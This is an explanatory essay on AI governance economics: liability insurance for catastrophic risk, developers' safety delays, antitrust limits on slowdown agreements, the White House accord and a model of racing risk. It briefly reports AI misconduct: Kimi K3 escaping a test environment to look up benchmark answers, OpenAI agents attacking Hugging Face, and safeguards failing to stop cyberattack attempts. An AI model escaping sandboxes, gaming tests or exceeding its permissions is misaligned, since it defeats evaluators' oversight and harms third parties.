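Liability law can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developer owns. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have refused.

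These figures date from 2025 and probably understate what the leading start-ups could pay now. But insurance is limited to $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cause far greater losses. If 100,000 people died and a court valued each life at $10 million, damages would total $1 trillion, and no court could collect damages if a disaster killed everyone.

Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem, and suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A start-up that falls behind may lose its investors within a year or two, which is a more pressing threat than a rare lawsuit. In the earlier example, a developer gained $2 billion by skipping tests. If skipping them raised the chance of a $20 billion liability by one percentage point, the expected cost would be only $0.2 billion, so the developer would still skip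 them.

There is some evidence that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers thought safety research should have higher priority. Fewer chose the answer "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased decisions.

Insurers could act as private regulators by inspecting developers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. They have little reason to do so for catastrophes, because existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for any one claim. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage.

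Trout proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against a narrow set of catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer would not have to underprice risks to win their business. Less competition among insurers might therefore make competition among developers safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

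In the example, higher premiums alone would not stop a developer from skipping tests, since a fair premium would rise by only 0.2 billion. If developers could not legally operate without cover, the insurer could demand the tests from all of them, much as a common rule would. But an insurer owned by the developers might be reluctant to refuse cover to one of its owners.

### What developers have done

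In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some of the abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its new open-weight model, for the sake of safety by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The company said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open releases, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Developers have particular reason to be careful with open weights because they cannot recall a model or update its safeguards once people have downloaded it.

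*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot thus showed real restraint by letting a direct rival keep the lead on this test, but doing so probably cost the company little. The model kept its general coding skills, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Most customers pay for those skills and have no use for hacking ability. The released model is also far better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot limited the increase in danger but did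 not prevent it.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned chips, and in August K3 had escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. British and American government testers had also examined K3. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. A week before the new release, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Training takes longer than a week, so the proposal alone cannot explain the decision, though Moonshot may have expected it.

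OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a show of caution was useful.

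Delaying the release of an AI system protects users, but it does not necessarily slow development. Rivals also wait longer to see what the system can do, which makes mutual restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The developer could offset this by letting outside evaluators publish what the system can do before its release.

Anthropic's decision in November is closer to pacing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the delay is evidence that a developer may sometimes slow down despite competition.

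Even so, a developer that postpones pre-training can keep improving its existing models. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by putting K3 through much more late-stage training, and its score on the hacking test still more than doubled. A delay of a few weeks might also set Anthropic back very little if it was short of chips or still preparing the run. Its rivals' next steps will be more informative. If OpenAI and Google postpone their own large training runs, developers may be able to coordinate their pace without a formal agreement. If they go ahead and Anthropic then hurries to catch up, that would look more like the race in which one firm's restraint achieves little.

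## Whether developers can cooperate on safety and still compete

Developers may slow down without an agreement if each can see that the others have done so, but an explicit agreement would be more dependable. Such an agreement would resemble those that competition law forbids, because customers get worse products when competitors agree to improve them more slowly. The case for allowing it is stronger if developers would still compete on price and quality while it lasted.

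### The September calls and the lawsuit

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down but not to stop training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was drastically speeding up AI research, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every developer, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Amodei warned that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

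OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

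According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. From this, the subscribers argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

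Public support for a slowdown is not in itself an agreement. American law lets competitors make the same choice independently, even after watching each other, and lets them lobby together for new laws. The kind of pacing modeled by Fudenberg and Koh could therefore be legal. The weeks of private contact may matter more to the case than the essays, depending on what the companies discussed.

### What American law allows

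Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as automatically illegal, so the companies cannot defend them by arguing that the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

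Joint research and safety standards normally fall under the rule of reason. Developers that design a shared test for dangerous capabilities can still each decide what to build and what to charge. An agreement on how fast to develop models is harder to classify, because a court might see it as a safety standard or as a limit on the output of better models.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument can fail. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price because it feared low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that the rule of reason does not support "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Developers could argue that safer models are better products, which is a benefit to competition. But the main reason for slowing down is to protect people who may never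 have bought anything from the developers, and courts may give that protection little or no weight.

There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the American government sued the largest carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install them. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation. If it was true, their cooperation on a safety problem delayed the solution.

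The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must apply the rule of reason to research ventures that qualify, and companies that notify the government of a venture pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose a case. The Act also covers organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Its definition of a research venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction protects secrets they have shared. Developers could probably use the Act to study together how to detect deception in models, but not to agree to slow their own training.

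Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. One precedent is a 2014 statement by the two federal competition agencies that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked about AI for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance of this kind. Such guidance would help developers share test results, but it would give less protection to an agreement on how fast to develop AI, because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

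A law that set the same maximum pace of AI development for every developer would avoid most of these difficulties. Developers would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with each other, and would not need to discuss their plans.

### Whether joint research leads to collusion

Regulators worry that companies that meet to discuss research will also discuss prices. But research cooperation can raise prices even if the companies never discuss them. Suppose a firm would gain 10 by undercutting its rivals and lose 6 when they cut their own prices in response. It would undercut them, because it would still come out ahead by 4. If the rivals would also expel it from a joint research venture worth 5 to it, its losses would total 11, so it would keep its price high.

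Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts looked for this effect in ventures registered under the American law. They could not observe secret agreements, so they used changes in market share. Suppose two partners face a third firm that always sells 2 units in the market from the earlier examples, where demand is P = 10 − Q and a unit costs 2.

| What the two partners do | Their sales | Price | Their market share |
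|---|---|---|---|
| Compete with each other | 4.0 | 4.00 | 67% |
| Cut their unit cost to 1 through joint research, and still compete | 4.7 | 3.33 | 70% |
| Restrict their sales together | 3.0 | 5.00 | 60% |

Partners in a research venture gain market share if the research is useful and lose it if they collude, because colluding firms sell less to keep prices up. Duso and colleagues (2014) found that large networks of ventures between direct competitors tended to reduce the members' market share and harm consumers. Ventures between firms that did not compete made those firms more efficient.

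Michelle Sovinsky and Eric Helland used a change in cartel enforcement to test whether firms join research ventures partly to collude. In 1993 the American government began to guarantee that the first member to report a cartel would escape prosecution, which made collusion riskier but did not affect the value of research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the change should have made no difference. Sovinsky and Helland estimated that it made telecommunications and computer firms about a third less likely to join a given venture. This suggests that some firms joined partly to collude, though the evidence is indirect because it concerns who joined and not what they charged. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Sigrid Suetens, pairs of players who could make binding agreements on research also tended to set higher prices.

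These results are a reason for caution in AI, because the leading developers are few, compete directly and may soon meet in several safety bodies at once. The results do not show that most joint research is harmful. A safety body would be less useful for collusion if its members could not expel anyone, and if developers kept safety work away from the staff who set prices.

### Limiting research without limiting sales

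The effect of a slowdown on customers depends on what the developers limit. In Gan's main case, racing developers have 45% of their computing power left for customers. If a rule limited capability research to 10%, they would have 85% left. An agreement to build fewer data centres would also slow research, but it would leave less computing power for customers and push prices up. This is a reason to treat limits on research differently from limits on output, as Gan suggests.

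Customers value better models, so a limit on research would weaken competition over quality. Developers could still compete to make their models cheaper, faster, more reliable and easier to adapt. Price competition might increase as other developers caught up with the leader, which could then no longer charge extra for abilities only its model had. It might instead decrease if slower progress helped pricing software learn to keep prices high. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

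Checking that everyone obeys the limit creates another danger, because it could show a developer its rivals' spare computing power and release dates, and therefore how hard they could compete for its customers. The evaluators Amodei proposes could reduce this danger by reviewing each developer's plans and telling the others only whether it had kept to the limit. He compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

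Computing power is also an imperfect measure of speed, so a limit on computing power alone would loosen every year as methods improved. Limiting capability instead would avoid this problem, but it would require tests that rivals trusted and could not easily cheat.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to update safety standards.

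Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

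Gan accepts that the audits could make AI safer, but points out that the accord does not limit speed, so each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the three developers in the model kept to their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the developers increase the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Making the four layers of control compulsory would not change this.

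This may slightly underestimate the accord, which requires companies to fix the problems that auditors find. Fixing a serious fault could take months, which would slow down a developer that could not release its model in the meantime. But the accord lets the company decide when a fault is fixed and does not require it to publish the auditor's findings, so its rivals could not be sure that it had waited.

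### Amodei's November proposals and their critics

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training. To limit how fast AI could improve itself, it would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

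David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Officials had already called the request for an exemption from competition law "moat-digging", meaning building defences against competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

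Some critics who want more regulation are also suspicious. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

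A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so these motives do not show whether the rule is good, but they are a reason to look at how it would affect competitors. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and each must wait three months before using a much stronger model in its research. The follower gains three months while the leader waits, then loses them during its own wait, so the leader ends up six months ahead again. If the law instead barred everyone from exceeding a certain capability until a fixed date, the follower could catch up. The critics' concern is therefore stronger for an equal wait than for a fixed ceiling. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators also cost a small developer a larger share of its income, but the government could pay for them.

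### Three arrangements compared

Developers could keep competing under safety rules alone, keep competing under a common rule on speed, or be replaced by a single government-regulated project. The table compares how well each arrangement would do the four jobs of competition and how it would affect the shared hazard.

| | Rivals under safety rules | Rivals under a common rule on speed | Regulated single project |
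|---|---|---|---|
| **Low prices** | Rivals undercut each other | Rivals can still undercut each other, but may find it easier to collude | A regulator sets prices and has no rival's costs to compare |
| **Knowledge** | Several developers try different approaches | The same, with fewer large trials at the frontier | One organisation decides what to try |
| **Innovation** | Fastest | New abilities arrive later, while work on cost and reliability continues | Depends on the project's managers and the government |
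| **Dispersed power** | Several developers | Several developers, but the body that sets the limit gains power | One developer, closely tied to the government |
| **Shared hazard** | Audits help, but the race continues | Lower, if the rule binds every serious rival | No race at home, though one abroad may continue |

Under all three arrangements, the shops, hospitals and law firms that use AI could keep competing. If developers competed under safety rules alone, these users would get better AI soonest and at competitive prices. A common rule would delay better AI for all of them alike. A single project could favour some users over others unless the law required it to serve everyone on the same terms.

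If Gan is right about the race, safety rules alone would miss most of the possible reduction in risk. A regulated single project reduces competition the most and would need the kind of price and quality rules that Goldstein and Salib oppose. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Goldstein and Salib criticise, suggest that the government could regulate AI companies' prices and products, or finance a public competitor. A public competitor would keep some of the checks that a single project lacks.

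A common speed limit delays development. Gan's main case shows how much safety improves for a given delay if three developers all keep to the same limit.

| Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 22 | 66% |
| 10% | 28 | 52% |
| 5% | 33 | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

Delay would also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If the most capable AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 25 million more people would die under the slowest rule in the table, which delays it by 51 months. Each percentage point of risk that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so by this count the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.3 points. If a catastrophe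 would kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold is about 3 points. Someone who thinks racing adds only a point or two of risk, or that researchers would learn little by waiting, could reasonably reject a delay this long and still accept a shorter one.

How long a country can safely delay also depends on foreign rivals. If an American rule imposed a 15-month delay and Chinese developers, who are only months behind, kept going, they could take the lead before the delay ended. The most dangerous research would then happen where the rule doesn't apply. A short wait like the one Amodei proposes fits within the American lead. The longer delays in the table would need China's cooperation. The first sign of such cooperation is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to in September.
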